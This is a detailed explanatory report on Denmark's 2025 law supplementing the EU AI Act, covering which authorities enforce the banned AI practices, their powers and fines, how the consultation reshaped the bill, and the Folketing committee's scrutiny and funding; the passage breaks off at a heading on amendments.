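# Who steered Denmark's 2025 law supplementing the EU AI Act

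## What did the EU AI Act require of Denmark, and what does the Danish law say?

Act No. 467 of 14 May 2025 (the 2025 Act) is a thirteen-section Danish statute for enforcing the European Union's bans on certain uses of artificial intelligence. It names the authorities that enforce the bans in Denmark, gives them powers of investigation and makes breaches punishable by fine. The bans come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the EU adopted in June 2024 as a common set of rules for its member states. Caroline Stage Olsen, the minister for digital affairs, introduced the 2025 Act in the Folketing, the Danish parliament, as bill L 154 on 26 February 2025. Its official text is Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025). The 2025 Act took effect on 2 August 2025 and does not apply to the Faroe Islands or Greenland.

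The bill came with some thirty pages of explanatory notes, printed in *Forslag til Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025) from Digitaliseringsministeriet, the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Danish courts use such notes to help interpret statutes. These notes are important because many of the limits on the authorities' powers appear only there, not in the Danish law itself.

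### Why a directly applicable regulation needs a national law

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so no parliament has to copy it into national law. States generally may not keep their own rules on the same matter. The Folketing printed the whole AI Act as an annex to the 2025 Act, but according to a footnote, this was for convenience and does not affect the regulation's force.

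The AI Act still leaves two jobs to each state. Article 70 requires each state to appoint at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems and their users follow the rules and acts against breaches. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the single point of contact for the public, other states and the EU. Article 99 requires each state to set penalties that are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Danish law had no rules on either matter, so if a company in Denmark had broken one of the bans, no Danish body would have had a mandate under the AI Act to stop or punish it.

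The timetable made this pressing. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The chapters on authorities and penalties followed on 2 August 2025, together with rules for general-purpose AI models. Most of the rest was due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the high-risk dates.

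For six months, the bans were binding but no authority could impose a penalty for breaking them. Digitaliseringsministeriet pointed out that private parties could still bring civil claims during that time. The 2025 Act took effect on the day this period ended. To meet that date, the ministry set aside the Danish practice of starting business legislation on one of two fixed days a year. It also limited the bill, L 154, to the parts of the AI Act that applied by August 2025, and promised a second bill for the rest.

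### Who enforces which ban

Article 5(1) of the AI Act originally listed eight prohibited practices, in points a to h. Section 2 of Denmark's 2025 Act divides seven of them between the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), which sits under the minister for digital affairs, and the Danish Data Protection Agency (Datatilsynet).

| Point | What it bans, in short | Enforcer in Denmark |
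|---|---|---|
| a | AI that uses subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques on people | Agency for Digital Government |
| b | AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | Agency for Digital Government |
| c | Social scoring that leads to harmful or unfavourable treatment | Agency for Digital Government |
| d | Predicting whether a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits | Datatilsynet, outside the justice opt-out |
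| e | Building face-recognition databases by untargeted collection of images from the internet or CCTV | Agency for Digital Government |
| f | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Agency for Digital Government |
| g | Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, belief or sexuality | Datatilsynet, outside the justice opt-out |
| h | Live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | None; not binding on Denmark |

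Each point carries further conditions. The ban on manipulation, for instance, requires that the system cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The Agency is thus the main enforcer, as well as Denmark's notifying authority and single point of contact. Section 9 allows it, after negotiating with the minister, to write rules on how certifying organisations gain and lose their approval. It could require, for example, accreditation from DANAK, the Danish accreditation body. The choice of these authorities and no others drew objections in the consultation, and the only reason the ministry gave for it was that they had the necessary experience and insight.

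Courts needed separate rules because an agency that inspected how judges use AI to decide cases would be supervising the judges. When a court uses AI in its administration, the Court Administration (Domstolsstyrelsen) enforces the bans. When a court uses AI in judging, that court decides the matter itself, and the losing side has four weeks to appeal to a higher court.

Article 70 also requires the authorities to be independent. Digitaliseringsministeriet read this as functional independence, meaning that the Agency remains part of the minister's organisation but the government cannot instruct it in individual cases, or on which cases to take up or what guidance to issue. Section 3 of the 2025 Act also supports independence by barring appeals of an authority's decision to another administrative body, so a company that disagrees has to go to court.

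The EU has added two bans since the Folketing passed the Act. Points ba and bb, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, cover AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Because they sit between points b and c, the Danish phrase "points a–c", read literally, would make the Agency responsible for them, and the penalty clause for "points a–g" would make breaches punishable. But the Folketing wrote those ranges before the new points existed, and the Danish wording in force in July 2026 does not mention them. A defendant could fairly argue that a criminal provision has to be clearer.

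### What the justice opt-out removes

Protocol 22 to the EU treaties exempts Denmark from EU cooperation on policing and justice. The exemption covers part of the AI Act, which has two legal bases. Most of the act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the internal market, and this part binds Denmark in full. Some rules on law enforcement rest on Article 16, which concerns personal data. These rules do not bind Denmark where they govern how member states process data in police work and criminal justice.

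Recital 41 of the AI Act lists the rules that do not bind Denmark. Point h of Article 5(1) does not apply at all, and neither do the detailed conditions attached to it in Article 5(2) to (6). Point g does not apply when police and criminal justice authorities use biometric categorisation, and point d does not apply when they use crime-prediction systems. The AI Act therefore does not stop Danish police from running live face recognition in a public square, so any limit has to come from other law.

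This is why the 2025 Act refers throughout to points a to g. It also means Datatilsynet is responsible for less than section 2 alone suggests. It covers points d and g only where the opt-out does not apply, which on a natural reading means selling such systems and using them for purposes other than policing and criminal justice. The opt-out does not affect the new bans from 2026, because the regulation that introduced them is based on Article 114 alone.

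### Powers to investigate and to stop a system

Sections 5 to 8 of the Danish law set out the authorities' powers. A 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance sets minimum powers for authorities that check products, and the AI Act was due to extend those powers to AI systems from August 2026. Digitaliseringsministeriet chose to give the Danish authorities comparable powers a year earlier.

Under section 5, an authority can demand all the information it needs for its supervision, including information it needs only to determine whether it has jurisdiction over a case. Those who develop or supply AI systems must answer, as must those who use them professionally ("deployers" in the AI Act) and importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. People who are merely affected by a system do not have to. An authority can ask for technical specifications, data and access to software, but only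 as far as the case strictly requires, and it must protect trade secrets such as source code.

The right against self-incrimination sets a firmer limit. Once there is a concrete suspicion that the answers would reveal an offence, the authority cannot compel those answers and must leave the case to the police. Because Denmark has made every breach of points a to g a criminal offence, the power to demand answers is strongest early on, while the authority is still finding out what a system does, and weakens as the evidence builds up.

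Section 6 lets the authorities enter business premises at any time without a court order if they show identification. They can test an AI system on the spot and bring independent experts, and the police can help them get in. The power does not cover private homes. The Act's one condition is that the visit be necessary to check compliance. The notes add that the authority must normally try a written demand first, announce the visit unless there is a risk that evidence will disappear, and document what it did. They also say that experts who compete with the inspected company cannot take part.

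The ministry defended not requiring a court order by arguing that applying for one takes time and resources and would be a mere formality, because the visit has to be necessary anyway. It also expected inspections without a warrant to deter companies from using banned systems. The "mere formality" argument is weak because it assumes that the authority has judged necessity correctly, which is what a judge would check. The safeguards in the notes are real, but the authority applies them to itself and a court can review them only afterwards.

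Section 7 allows the authorities to publish their decisions, including the name of the company or person concerned. According to the notes, they may not do this routinely. They must weigh the public interest in each case and must not publish if the damage would be disproportionate.

Under section 8 an authority can order anyone in the supply chain, deployers included, to comply with the bans. It can also temporarily ban supplying, marketing or otherwise making available a system that may pose a risk, for as long as it needs to examine the system. The ministry meant this for cases with a presumption of real danger, not for minor paperwork errors.

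### Criminal fines

Article 99 of the AI Act provides for administrative fines, which regulators in many countries impose themselves. It also lets a state leave the decision to its courts if its legal system calls for that, as Denmark did. Section 10 of the 2025 Act makes it a criminal offence, punishable by fine, to breach points a to g of Article 5(1). The same applies to giving an authority false, incomplete or misleading information, withholding information it has validly demanded, obstructing an inspection, and ignoring an order or a temporary ban. Refusing to hand over a password during an inspection can be an offence. Offenders can be imprisoned only if the same conduct breaks another law that provides for prison.

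The 2025 Act does not specify fine amounts. Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fines, and within those limits the court weighs factors such as the gravity and duration of the breach, any profit from it, and whether the company reported itself. Breaches can be prosecuted for up to five years. The ordinary Danish limit for an offence punishable only by fine is two years, but the ministry wanted longer because it expected some cases to be large and complex.

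Public bodies are largely exempt from these fines. Under the Danish Criminal Code, the state and the municipalities face criminal liability only for activities comparable to those of a private business. A municipality that used a banned social-scoring system in its decisions about citizens could be ordered to stop, and individual officials might be personally liable, but a court could not fine the municipality. This is a considerable gap for a ban such as point c, which obviously applies to government.

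Section 11 lets the minister for digital affairs, after negotiating with the minister of justice, make rules allowing the authorities to offer an out-of-court fine to an offender who pleads guilty and agrees to pay. Digitaliseringsministeriet confined this to simple, uniform cases in which the facts are beyond doubt and the normal level of fine is settled, and did not expect to use it until the authorities had built up extensive practice. Building up that practice could take a while. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis written a year after the bans began to apply, found no announced enforcement action on prohibited practices.

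### An employer who reads emotions

Suppose a company in Denmark runs a call centre and buys software that infers from its employees' voices whether they are bored or angry. This appears to fall under point f, so the Agency for Digital Government would be responsible for it.

If an employee complains, the Agency can write to the company under section 5 to ask what the software does, who supplied it and who sees the results. The company may reply that the software only measures call quality. If the Agency cannot settle the question on paper, it can visit under section 6, normally with notice, and have an expert test the software on site. The ministry had this kind of case in mind, since its example of an on-site test is examining datasets and algorithms to see whether a system serves to recognise emotions.

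The answer may still be open to argument. Point f makes an exception for medical and safety purposes, so a system that detects fatigue in drivers may be lawful, while one that grades the mood of telephone staff is not. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that Article 5 requires case-by-case assessment and that the European Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding.

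If the Agency concludes that the software is illegal, it can order the employer to stop using it and can publish the decision. A temporary ban would fit the supplier better than the employer, because section 8 ties such bans to making a system available and does not mention use. The Agency may not be the supplier's supervisor, however, because under the 2026 regulation the Commission's AI Office alone supervises suppliers that also built the general-purpose model underlying their product, with some exceptions. The Agency would still supervise the employer.

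To have a company fined, the Agency must report it to the police and attach its own assessment of the case, including how large the fine should be. The prosecution then brings the case, and a court decides guilt and the size of the fine. The ministry described this procedure for offenders who turn down an out-of-court fine, but until the minister makes rules under section 11, it is the only way to impose a penalty.

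For a banned practice, the maximum fine for a large company is EUR 35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million. If the call centre belongs to a group with a turnover of EUR 1 billion, the maximum is EUR 70 million.

For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies instead. A call centre with a turnover of EUR 4 million could pay at most 7% of that, or EUR 280,000. If either company misled the Agency in its reply, that offence would have a separate ceiling, set in the same way from EUR 7.5 million and 1% of turnover. The ceiling would be EUR 10 million for the group and EUR 40,000 for the call centre.

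For a prohibited practice, a medium-sized company with a turnover of EUR 100 million faces a maximum fine of EUR 7 million, while a company with the same turnover but too many employees to count as medium-sized faces a maximum of EUR 35 million. In 2026 the European Union extended the lower-figure rule to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the medium-sized category, but only for breaches of the AI Act other than the prohibited practices.

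## Who drew up the bill, and what did the consultation change?

Caroline Stage Olsen, of the centrist Moderates (Moderaterne), became Denmark's minister for digital affairs on 29 August 2024, six months before she introduced L 154. Under her predecessor, Marie Bjerre of the Liberal Party (Venstre), the ministry had already chosen the Agency for Digital Government as coordinating supervisor for AI. In its *Høringssvar vedr. forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2024), the engineers' association IDA fully backed giving the Agency and Datatilsynet the job, but other bodies made the Agency's role the main dispute of the consultation.

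### The choice Stage Olsen inherited

The ministry announced its choice in a press release on 10 April 2024, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act. The Danish Institute for Human Rights later cited the press release in its consultation response. On 23 May Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, a member of the Folketing for the Socialist People's Party (SF), asked the minister in question 178 how supervision by the Agency fitted with Article 70, which requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias.

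Bjerre (2024), in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 23. maj 2024*, answered on 6 June that only a few provisions of the AI Act require the same independence as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Her example was Article 74(8), which requires states to choose, for certain high-risk systems, either their data protection authority or another body appointed on the same conditions. She read Article 70 as requiring the same independence as the EU's market surveillance regulation, because both laws follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's template for product safety rules. On this reading, an ordinary agency under a minister can supervise AI, just as Sikkerhedsstyrelsen, the Danish Safety Technology Authority, supervises many other products.

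It remained unclear how the Agency and Datatilsynet would share the work. In November the lawyers' association Danske Advokater wrote that this had been uncertain over the summer, and cited another of the minister's answers, from 20 June, as one sign of that. It warned that both authorities might still claim the same cases.

### What the minister did and what officials did

Stage Olsen presented the bill on 26 February 2025. In her *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (2025), the written statement that accompanies a new bill, she summarised the bill, recommended it to the Folketing and announced further legislation for the next parliamentary year. The same day she sent the consultation papers to the digital committee with a short letter, signed Caroline Stage (2025), reporting a number of minor technical changes and some substantive ones. She did not defend the choice of the Agency in either document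 or attribute any particular change to herself. As minister she was responsible for the bill and could have reversed Bjerre's choice, as the government's advisory Data Ethics Council asked, but she kept it.

The Agency ran the consultation, and one of its officials received the responses. The bill carries the Agency's name and file number, 2024-6806. The same number appears on the ministry's consultation memo, *Høringsnotat om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2024), next to initials that match that official's. The bodies consulted also treated the Agency as the author. Datatilsynet, for instance, asked the Agency to rewrite section 2 and reconsider its cost estimate.

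Most replies in the memo are in the ministry's name, but a few come from the Agency. One of these is to the Institute for Human Rights, which had questioned how independent an agency under a minister would be in practice.

The Agency therefore managed the bill from the consultation until its introduction, and very probably drafted most of it. The bill names no drafter, and the Ministry of Justice also checked the legal drafting, so it is unclear from the documents who wrote each clause. Danish agencies commonly prepare legislation for their ministers, but this law gave the Agency itself the leading role, and the Agency helped to answer the objections to that role.

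### How the draft became the bill

The ministry published the draft, *Forslag til Lov om supplerende bestemmelser*, on 1 November 2024, with comments due by 29 November. The consultation memo lists more than fifty consulted bodies and sixteen responses, three of them dated after the deadline. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, was on the list but did not respond, although its members are obvious users of public-sector AI. The memo is dated 29 November 2024, but officials must have finished it later, because it includes a reply to a letter from January 2025.

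| Matter | Draft, 1 November 2024 | Bill, 26 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcers | Agency and Datatilsynet | The same two, plus the Court Administration and the courts |
| Division of the bans | None | Five to the Agency, two to Datatilsynet |
| Independence | Section 3 required full independence and ruled out government instructions | No such clause; explained in the notes |
| Orders and temporary bans | Possible only under further rules | Authorities can issue them directly |
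| Information companies must give | Whatever the authority deemed necessary | Whatever is necessary |
| People affected by an AI system | Also had to answer | Exempt |
| Punishable practices | Points a to h | Points a to g |
| Rules on out-of-court fines | Made by the Agency or Datatilsynet | Made by the minister for digital affairs |
| Supervisors for high-risk AI | Minister could appoint them | Left to the second bill |

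Some of these changes corrected mistakes. The draft would have made it a crime to breach point h, the ban on live biometric identification by police, although according to its own notes point h did not apply in Denmark because of the justice opt-out. Other changes gave the enforcers more power. Under the draft, neither authority could have ordered a company to stop using a banned system until further rules were written. The bill itself gives them that power and makes it an offence to ignore such an order.

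IT-Branchen, the trade association for IT companies, got the wording on information changed, though the ministry did not admit it. The association feared that cautious officials would demand more information than they needed, and asked for "necessary information" instead of "all information". The ministry replied that the clause already limited demands to what "is necessary", and underlined the words. But the draft had said "deemed" necessary, which leaves more to the authority's judgement. The ministry was quoting the new wording as if it had been there from the start. The new wording also gives a company a better argument in court, because it can dispute whether the information was in fact necessary.

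Danske Regioner, the association of the five regions that run Denmark's hospitals, obtained a clarification on fines. According to the notes to the draft, public authorities were not meant to face fines. The notes to the bill allow fines where an authority acts like a private business. The regions also wanted the law's limited scope stated in its text. The ministry instead removed the clause on high-risk supervisors and argued that this made the purpose clear.

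The ministry left comments about high-risk AI out of the memo if they did not concern the bill. But it briefly answered questions about Finanstilsynet, the financial regulator, from Finans Danmark, which represents banks, and F&P, which represents insurers and pension funds. The ministry told Finans Danmark that it intended to name further authorities in the second bill.

### Why the courts have their own supervisor

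The change that owed most to a single response came from the Court Administration. On 24 January 2025, eight weeks after the deadline, it wrote that it had not been on the consultation list and had only just noticed the draft. The memo nevertheless lists it as consulted. By agreement with the Agency, the Court Administration sent its comments to the Ministry of Justice, which was then checking the draft.

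The Court Administration argued that an administrative authority outside the court system could not supervise how courts use AI, because section 3 of the Danish constitution separates the courts from the executive. It proposed copying section 37 of the Danish Data Protection Act, which already has separate arrangements for the courts, or adding the Court Administration and the courts to the list of enforcers.

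The ministry accepted this for the prohibited practices and added the Court Administration and the courts to the bill introduced a month later. The Court Administration had asked for the same arrangement for high-risk systems, but the ministry left that to the second bill. When the Court Administration also warned that it could not do the work within its existing budget, the ministry mentioned its costs in the notes.

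### Datatilsynet's rank, tasks and money

The draft named Datatilsynet as a market surveillance authority without specifying what it would supervise. Datatilsynet, the lawyers, the regions, the Institute for Human Rights and the business groups all pointed this out. The Agency did not ask Datatilsynet for comments until 7 November, six days after the consultation opened.

Datatilsynet also objected to being ranked below the Agency. Under the draft, the Agency could write its own rules on inspections and orders, while Datatilsynet had to negotiate with the Agency before doing the same. Datatilsynet saw no reason for this difference, since the AI Act treats the two authorities as equals. It suggested putting the rules in the law itself or letting the minister for digital affairs make them after negotiating with the minister responsible for the authority concerned.

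The text changed on both points. The bill divides the bans between the two authorities and gives them identical powers to inspect and issue orders, and Datatilsynet no longer needs to consult the Agency before making rules. Danske Advokater asked for formal rules on coordination because two authorities might develop different standards for similar cases. The ministry refused to add them because it believed that cooperation and clear guidance would be enough.

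Datatilsynet had less success in seeking more funding. It wrote that its budget did not cover the new tasks, and that without more money its other cases would take longer and the quality of its work would suffer. Danske Advokater added that the government planned to cut Datatilsynet from 77 full-time posts in 2022 to 67 in 2028. In the notes to the bill, Digitaliseringsministeriet acknowledged that all three enforcers would have costs, but it attributed these to the EU regulation and still concluded that the bill itself had no significant effect on public spending. The notes to the draft had called the supervisors' costs significant, but the final version leaves out that word.

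### Inspections, appeals and the six months without an enforcer

Business groups mainly objected to inspections without a court order. Dansk Industri, the confederation of Danish industry, noted that the draft gave no reason for allowing them. It cited the Ministry of Justice's guidance on drafting laws, which requires a bill that dispenses with court orders to declare this as a negative consequence. It also invoked section 72 of the constitution, which protects against searches, and wanted a court order for every inspection. Dansk Erhverv, the Danish chamber of commerce, considered the power disproportionate.

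Dansk Erhverv recommended the approach of the Competition Act. IDA also cited competition law but argued the opposite, describing the draft's powers as familiar from the competition authority. Dansk Erhverv was right on this point, because the Competition Act requires a court order for inspections. Dansk Industri's constitutional argument is weaker, since section 72 of the constitution allows a statute to make exceptions, but its complaint about the missing reasons was justified.

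The ministry kept inspections without a court order, which meant the business groups did not get a requirement for a judge's prior approval, but it added reasons to the bill's notes, including the deterrent effect of such visits. It also made the condition for a visit slightly stricter, changing "deemed necessary" to "necessary", and deleted the authorities' power to write their own rules on how to carry out inspections.

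They also opposed out-of-court fines. Dansk Industri pointed out that the government had dropped the same idea from the Danish Data Protection Act, and wanted section 11 deleted. Dansk Erhverv wanted the courts to decide every case until they had developed a settled practice. The ministry kept section 11 but removed the enforcers' power to activate it. It assured both groups that nobody could issue such fines under the bill alone.

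Several bodies disliked the rule that companies can challenge decisions only in court. F&P suggested an appeals board, so that important cases would get two hearings. The Data Ethics Council warned that judges might struggle with the technology, and cited an average wait of 668 days for ordinary civil cases that go to a full hearing. The ministry replied that no superior authority should be able to overturn an independent supervisor's decisions, and it amended the bill's notes to mention the constitutional right to go to court. This reply works against an appeal to the minister, but less well against F&P's proposal, because an appeals board can itself be independent.

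FH, the main trade union confederation, cared most about the ban on reading employees' emotions. Its examples were software that infers a worker's mood from their voice, and tools that assess how staff feel about their workplace in order to prevent union activity or public criticism. FH pointed out that nobody could enforce the ban during its first six months, and asked the authorities to inform employers and start checks quickly.

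The ministry answered that Article 113 of the AI Act set the dates for both the bans and their enforcement, and that people could go to court in the meantime. It kept the starting date. Denmark was not late, because Article 113 sets the deadline for a state to have enforcers, but the ministry cited nothing that prevented Denmark from appointing them earlier. An earlier start would have required an earlier bill, however, since Stage Olsen introduced L 154 more than three weeks after the bans began to apply.

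### Is the Agency independent enough?

Danske Advokater argued that the Agency lacks Datatilsynet's full independence and that the government should reorganise it on Datatilsynet's model. The Data Ethics Council wanted Datatilsynet to be the only supervisor. It argued that Datatilsynet was more independent and already had relevant expertise, and that companies would find a single supervisor less confusing than divided responsibility.

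The ministry rejected the Council's proposal because, it argued, the AI Act envisages supervision by sector, so data protection authorities should not do the task alone. That argument is reasonable for high-risk AI in medical devices or banking, where knowledge of the sector matters, but it has little bearing on the prohibited practices, which were the subject of this bill. Article 70 requires only one market surveillance authority, and the ministry did not explain why the bans needed two. A better argument against the Council's proposal was that Datatilsynet was short of money even for the smaller share of the work.

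The ministry repeated Bjerre's reading of the law in its response to Danske Advokater. The GDPR requires each data protection authority to choose its own staff, who answer only to that authority, but the AI Act has no such rule. The ministry therefore thought it was enough for authorities to have functional independence, meaning freedom from government instructions. In the bill's notes, Digitaliseringsministeriet added that the work would go to an office in the Agency that already carried out independent supervision under other EU laws. It thought prescribing how the other authorities should organise their independence internally would be unnecessarily intrusive.

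This is a convincing interpretation of Article 70. If Article 70 already required the independence of a data protection authority, Article 74(8) would not need to require it separately for a few sensitive uses. The ministry's other comparison, with the EU's Digital Services Act, helps its case less. Article 50 of that law expressly forbids the national coordinator to take instructions from any other public authority. Article 70 of the AI Act contains no such ban, so it matters whether Danish law does.

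Section 3 of the draft required the supervisory authorities to act in full independence, without seeking or receiving instructions from the government. Critics had asked for stronger guarantees, but the bill dropped this clause, leaving the statute with weaker ones than the draft. The bill's section 3 only bars appeals to other administrative authorities, yet the ministry assured Danske Advokater that section 3 sufficiently secured the supervisors' independence. The consultation memo lists the new explanation in the notes among the changes but does not mention the deleted clause.

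The clause was probably deleted because Danish law should not repeat a regulation that already applies directly. The ministry used this argument to reject a yearly review of the supervisors' staffing. But the deleted clause went further than the wording of Article 70, so the ban on instructions now rests on the notes and on an interpretation of the regulation. Danish courts would probably respect the ban, but a later government could dispute it more easily than if it were in the law.

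The Data Ethics Council's main concern was indirect influence. It accepted that the Agency's managers could follow professional standards without fearing for their jobs, but asked how they would separate the matters on which they report to the minister from those on which they do not. A director could still guess what the minister would prefer, even though functional independence stops the minister from ordering the Agency to drop a case. The ministry referred the Council to its answer to Danske Advokater, which deals with instructions and ordinary conflict-of-interest rules but not with this problem. The risk is greatest when the suspected offender is a public body, for instance if a ministry or municipality used a system that amounted to social scoring. The Agency would then have to act against another part of government, possibly over a project its own minister supported.

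## What did the Folketing and its digital committee do with the bill?

The Folketing passed L 154 in ten weeks, replacing one word and adding another. Stage Olsen presented the bill on 26 February 2025, and its first reading, a general debate, followed on 13 March. The Committee on Digitalisation and IT (the digital committee) issued its report on 30 April. The agenda for 8 May (Folketinget, 2025) dates the second reading, which deals with amendments, to 6 May and lists the third for 8 May. *EU AI Act implementation Denmark published its national law* reports that the Folketing adopted the bill that day. King Frederik X gave royal assent on 14 May.

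The committee kept almost exactly to its timetable. The committee secretary, Nielsen (2025), in *Godkendt tidsplan for udvalgets behandling af lovforslaget*, set deadlines of 28 March for members' questions, 11 April for the minister's answers and 23 April for amendments. The timetable came out on 18 March, which gave members ten days to ask questions. But they had had the draft since 1 November 2024, when Stage Olsen sent it to them on the day the public consultation opened. Lack of time is therefore a poor explanation for why they changed so little.

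### The committee and its vote of 2024

The committee's 29 members came from twelve parties, except for one who belonged to no party group. The chair, Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, was from the opposition Socialist People's Party (SF), and the deputy chair, Rasmus Lund-Nielsen, was from the minister's own party, the Moderates. The three governing parties (the Social Democrats, Venstre and the Moderates) held 14 of the committee's seats and 85 of the 179 in the Folketing, so they needed some outside support to pass a bill. But if everyone voted, an opposition party would have needed 90 of the other 94 members, from the far left to the nationalist right, to force an amendment on them.

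Bech-Nielsen had wanted a different supervisor well before the bill existed. In December 2023, SF members Bech-Nielsen, Agersnap and Lorentzen Dehnhardt proposed ordering the government to set up an independent AI supervisor under Datatilsynet (*Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om oprettelse af et uafhængigt tilsyn med kunstig intelligens*, 2023). They also wanted to move Datatilsynet from the Ministry of Justice to the Folketing, which would have taken it out of the government.

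In a Folketing debate on 22 May 2024, a day after EU ministers gave the AI Act their final approval, the government defended its choice of the Agency for Digital Government, announced the month before. According to Folketingstidende, the official record of parliament, the government thought it sensible for one agency to both implement and supervise the AI Act. It added that the Agency already supervised several EU digital laws and was used to advising companies and public authorities. The next day, Bech-Nielsen put question 178, on the Agency's independence, to the minister.

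On 29 May 2024, nine parties on the committee recommended rejecting the proposal, and only SF, the Red-Green Alliance (Enhedslisten) and the Alternative (Alternativet) supported it, according to Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om oprettelse af et uafhængigt tilsyn med* (2024). The nine included most of the opposition, among them the Conservatives and Liberal Alliance.

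So the parties had already taken a position on the Agency's role, the most disputed feature of L 154, when the bill arrived. They had done so before the Data Ethics Council and Danske Advokater raised objections in that autumn's consultation, and no party formally reopened the matter in committee in response.

### Five questions, four of them from one member

| Question | Asked by | Asked | Answered | Subject |
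|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dina Raabjerg | 12 March | 9 April | Inspections without a court order |
| 2 | Dina Raabjerg | 12 March | 9 April | No appeal to another administrative body |
| 3 | Dina Raabjerg | 12 March | 9 April | Funding and expected number of cases |
| 4 | Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen | 18 March | 1 April | Whether other EU states also chose an agency |
| 5 | Dina Raabjerg | 23 April | 29 April | Why the bill showed no cost to the state |

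Raabjerg, the only Conservative on the committee, sent her first three questions the day before the first reading, and two of them referred directly to the consultation responses. Bech-Nielsen's single question came closest to the old dispute about the Agency. Digitaliseringsministeriet's reply, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 18. marts 2025* (2025), consisted almost entirely of information from the Agency. No member of a governing party asked a written question.

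Raabjerg first asked why the authorities could inspect businesses without a court order, when Danske Advokater and others had called this an unnecessary tightening of the EU rules. In Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Dina Raabjerg (KF) stillet den 12. marts 2025* (2025), Stage Olsen conceded that the AI Act does not directly require inspections without a court order. It requires effective supervision, and the ministry had decided that this power would make supervision effective. She repeated the ministry's arguments about deterrence and delay, and pointed out that the Danish act on products and market surveillance already allows such visits. The Competition Act, however, requires a court order for inspections.

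She also gave a fuller reason for calling a court order a formality. Inspection powers, she wrote, usually do not depend on the facts of a particular case, or the law describes those facts so loosely that they hardly matter. A judge would therefore have little to decide. This probably describes many Danish inspection laws accurately, but it is a circular defence of section 6, because the ministry wrote the loose condition itself. If the bill had required, say, a reasonable suspicion that a company was using a banned system, a judge would have had something to examine.

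The answer also made the power sound narrower than it is. Stage Olsen told the committee that the authorities could use it only where access was decisive for effective supervision, but Section 6 requires only that the visit be necessary, which is a weaker test. A company could cite her answer in court, since Danish judges may consult a minister's replies to a committee when they interpret a law, but the wording of the statute would carry more weight. After the answer, Raabjerg had two weeks to propose an amendment writing the stricter test into the bill, but she proposed none.

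Raabjerg's second question concerned the rule that companies can challenge a decision only in court. She noted that this would be expensive for companies and courts, and that the AI Act requires a way to challenge decisions. Stage (2025), in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Dina Raabjerg (KF) stillet den 12. marts 2025*, repeated the argument about the supervisors' independence that the ministry had made in the consultation. Stage added that the AI Act does not specify how companies must be able to challenge decisions, and that Danish laws on data protection and on the EU's Digital Services Act also bar administrative appeals. She did not respond to the point about cost, which may decide whether a small firm challenges an order to stop using a product.

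### What would supervision cost?

The committee had been asking about funding for AI supervision since before the AI Act became law. In June 2024 Bjerre (2024) told it that the budget was not yet settled. Raabjerg asked again in March 2025 how the ministry would finance supervision, and how many cases it expected in the first two years. Stage (2025), in *Svar på spørgsmål 3 fra Dina Raabjerg (KF) stillet den 12. marts*, replied that the government would ask the Folketing's Finance Committee for money for 2025. She had no estimate of the number of cases, but her officials had started work on one for 2026 onwards, when supervision of high-risk AI was due to begin.

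Raabjerg noticed that this did not fit the bill, which showed no financial consequences for the state. On 23 April, almost four weeks after the deadline for questions, she asked what supervision would cost and why the bill did not say. Stage (2025) denied any inconsistency six days later in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Dina Raabjerg (KF) stillet den 23. april 2025*. She argued that the AI Act obliged Denmark to set up supervision, so the cost came from the Act and not from the bill. She gave no figure because details of the funding depended on the Finance Committee's support.

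However, the funding request she signed the same day, 29 April, contained the amounts. The request, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Aktstykke nr. 212* (2025), asked the Finance Committee to release DKK 20 million (about EUR 2.7 million) from a reserve in the 2025 budget. The Ministry of Finance had already agreed. The digital committee completed its report on 30 April, relying on an answer that left the amount out.

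| Recipient | Wages | Other running costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency for Digital Government | DKK 5.7 million | DKK 12.3 million | DKK 18 million |
| Datatilsynet | None | DKK 2 million | DKK 2 million |

The money was for both the AI Act and the Data Act, an EU law that has applied since 12 September 2025 and gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate. The request did not divide the amounts between the two laws. It also covered preparations for supervising high-risk AI, so less than DKK 20 million, and perhaps much less, was available for enforcing the bans.

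The DKK 5.7 million for wages continued an amount that the Agency had received for the same purpose in 2024, so it did not pay for a larger staff either. The ministry stated that the number of government posts would not rise. If a post costs DKK 600,000 to 700,000 a year, the money pays for eight or nine people to work on both laws.

Datatilsynet, which had warned in the consultation that its budget did not cover the new tasks, received a ninth of the Agency's amount. The ministry described the planned level of implementation as low for both laws at Datatilsynet, but only for the Data Act at the Agency.

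That plan weakens Stage Olsen's answer to Raabjerg. She was right that EU law would have required Denmark to have some form of supervision even if the Folketing had rejected L 154. But the AI Act did not determine how thoroughly Datatilsynet would do its share, or require two main supervisors instead of one. Denmark made those decisions and would bear their costs, so the members who voted on the bill could reasonably expect it to include a cost estimate.

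### The two amendments and the report

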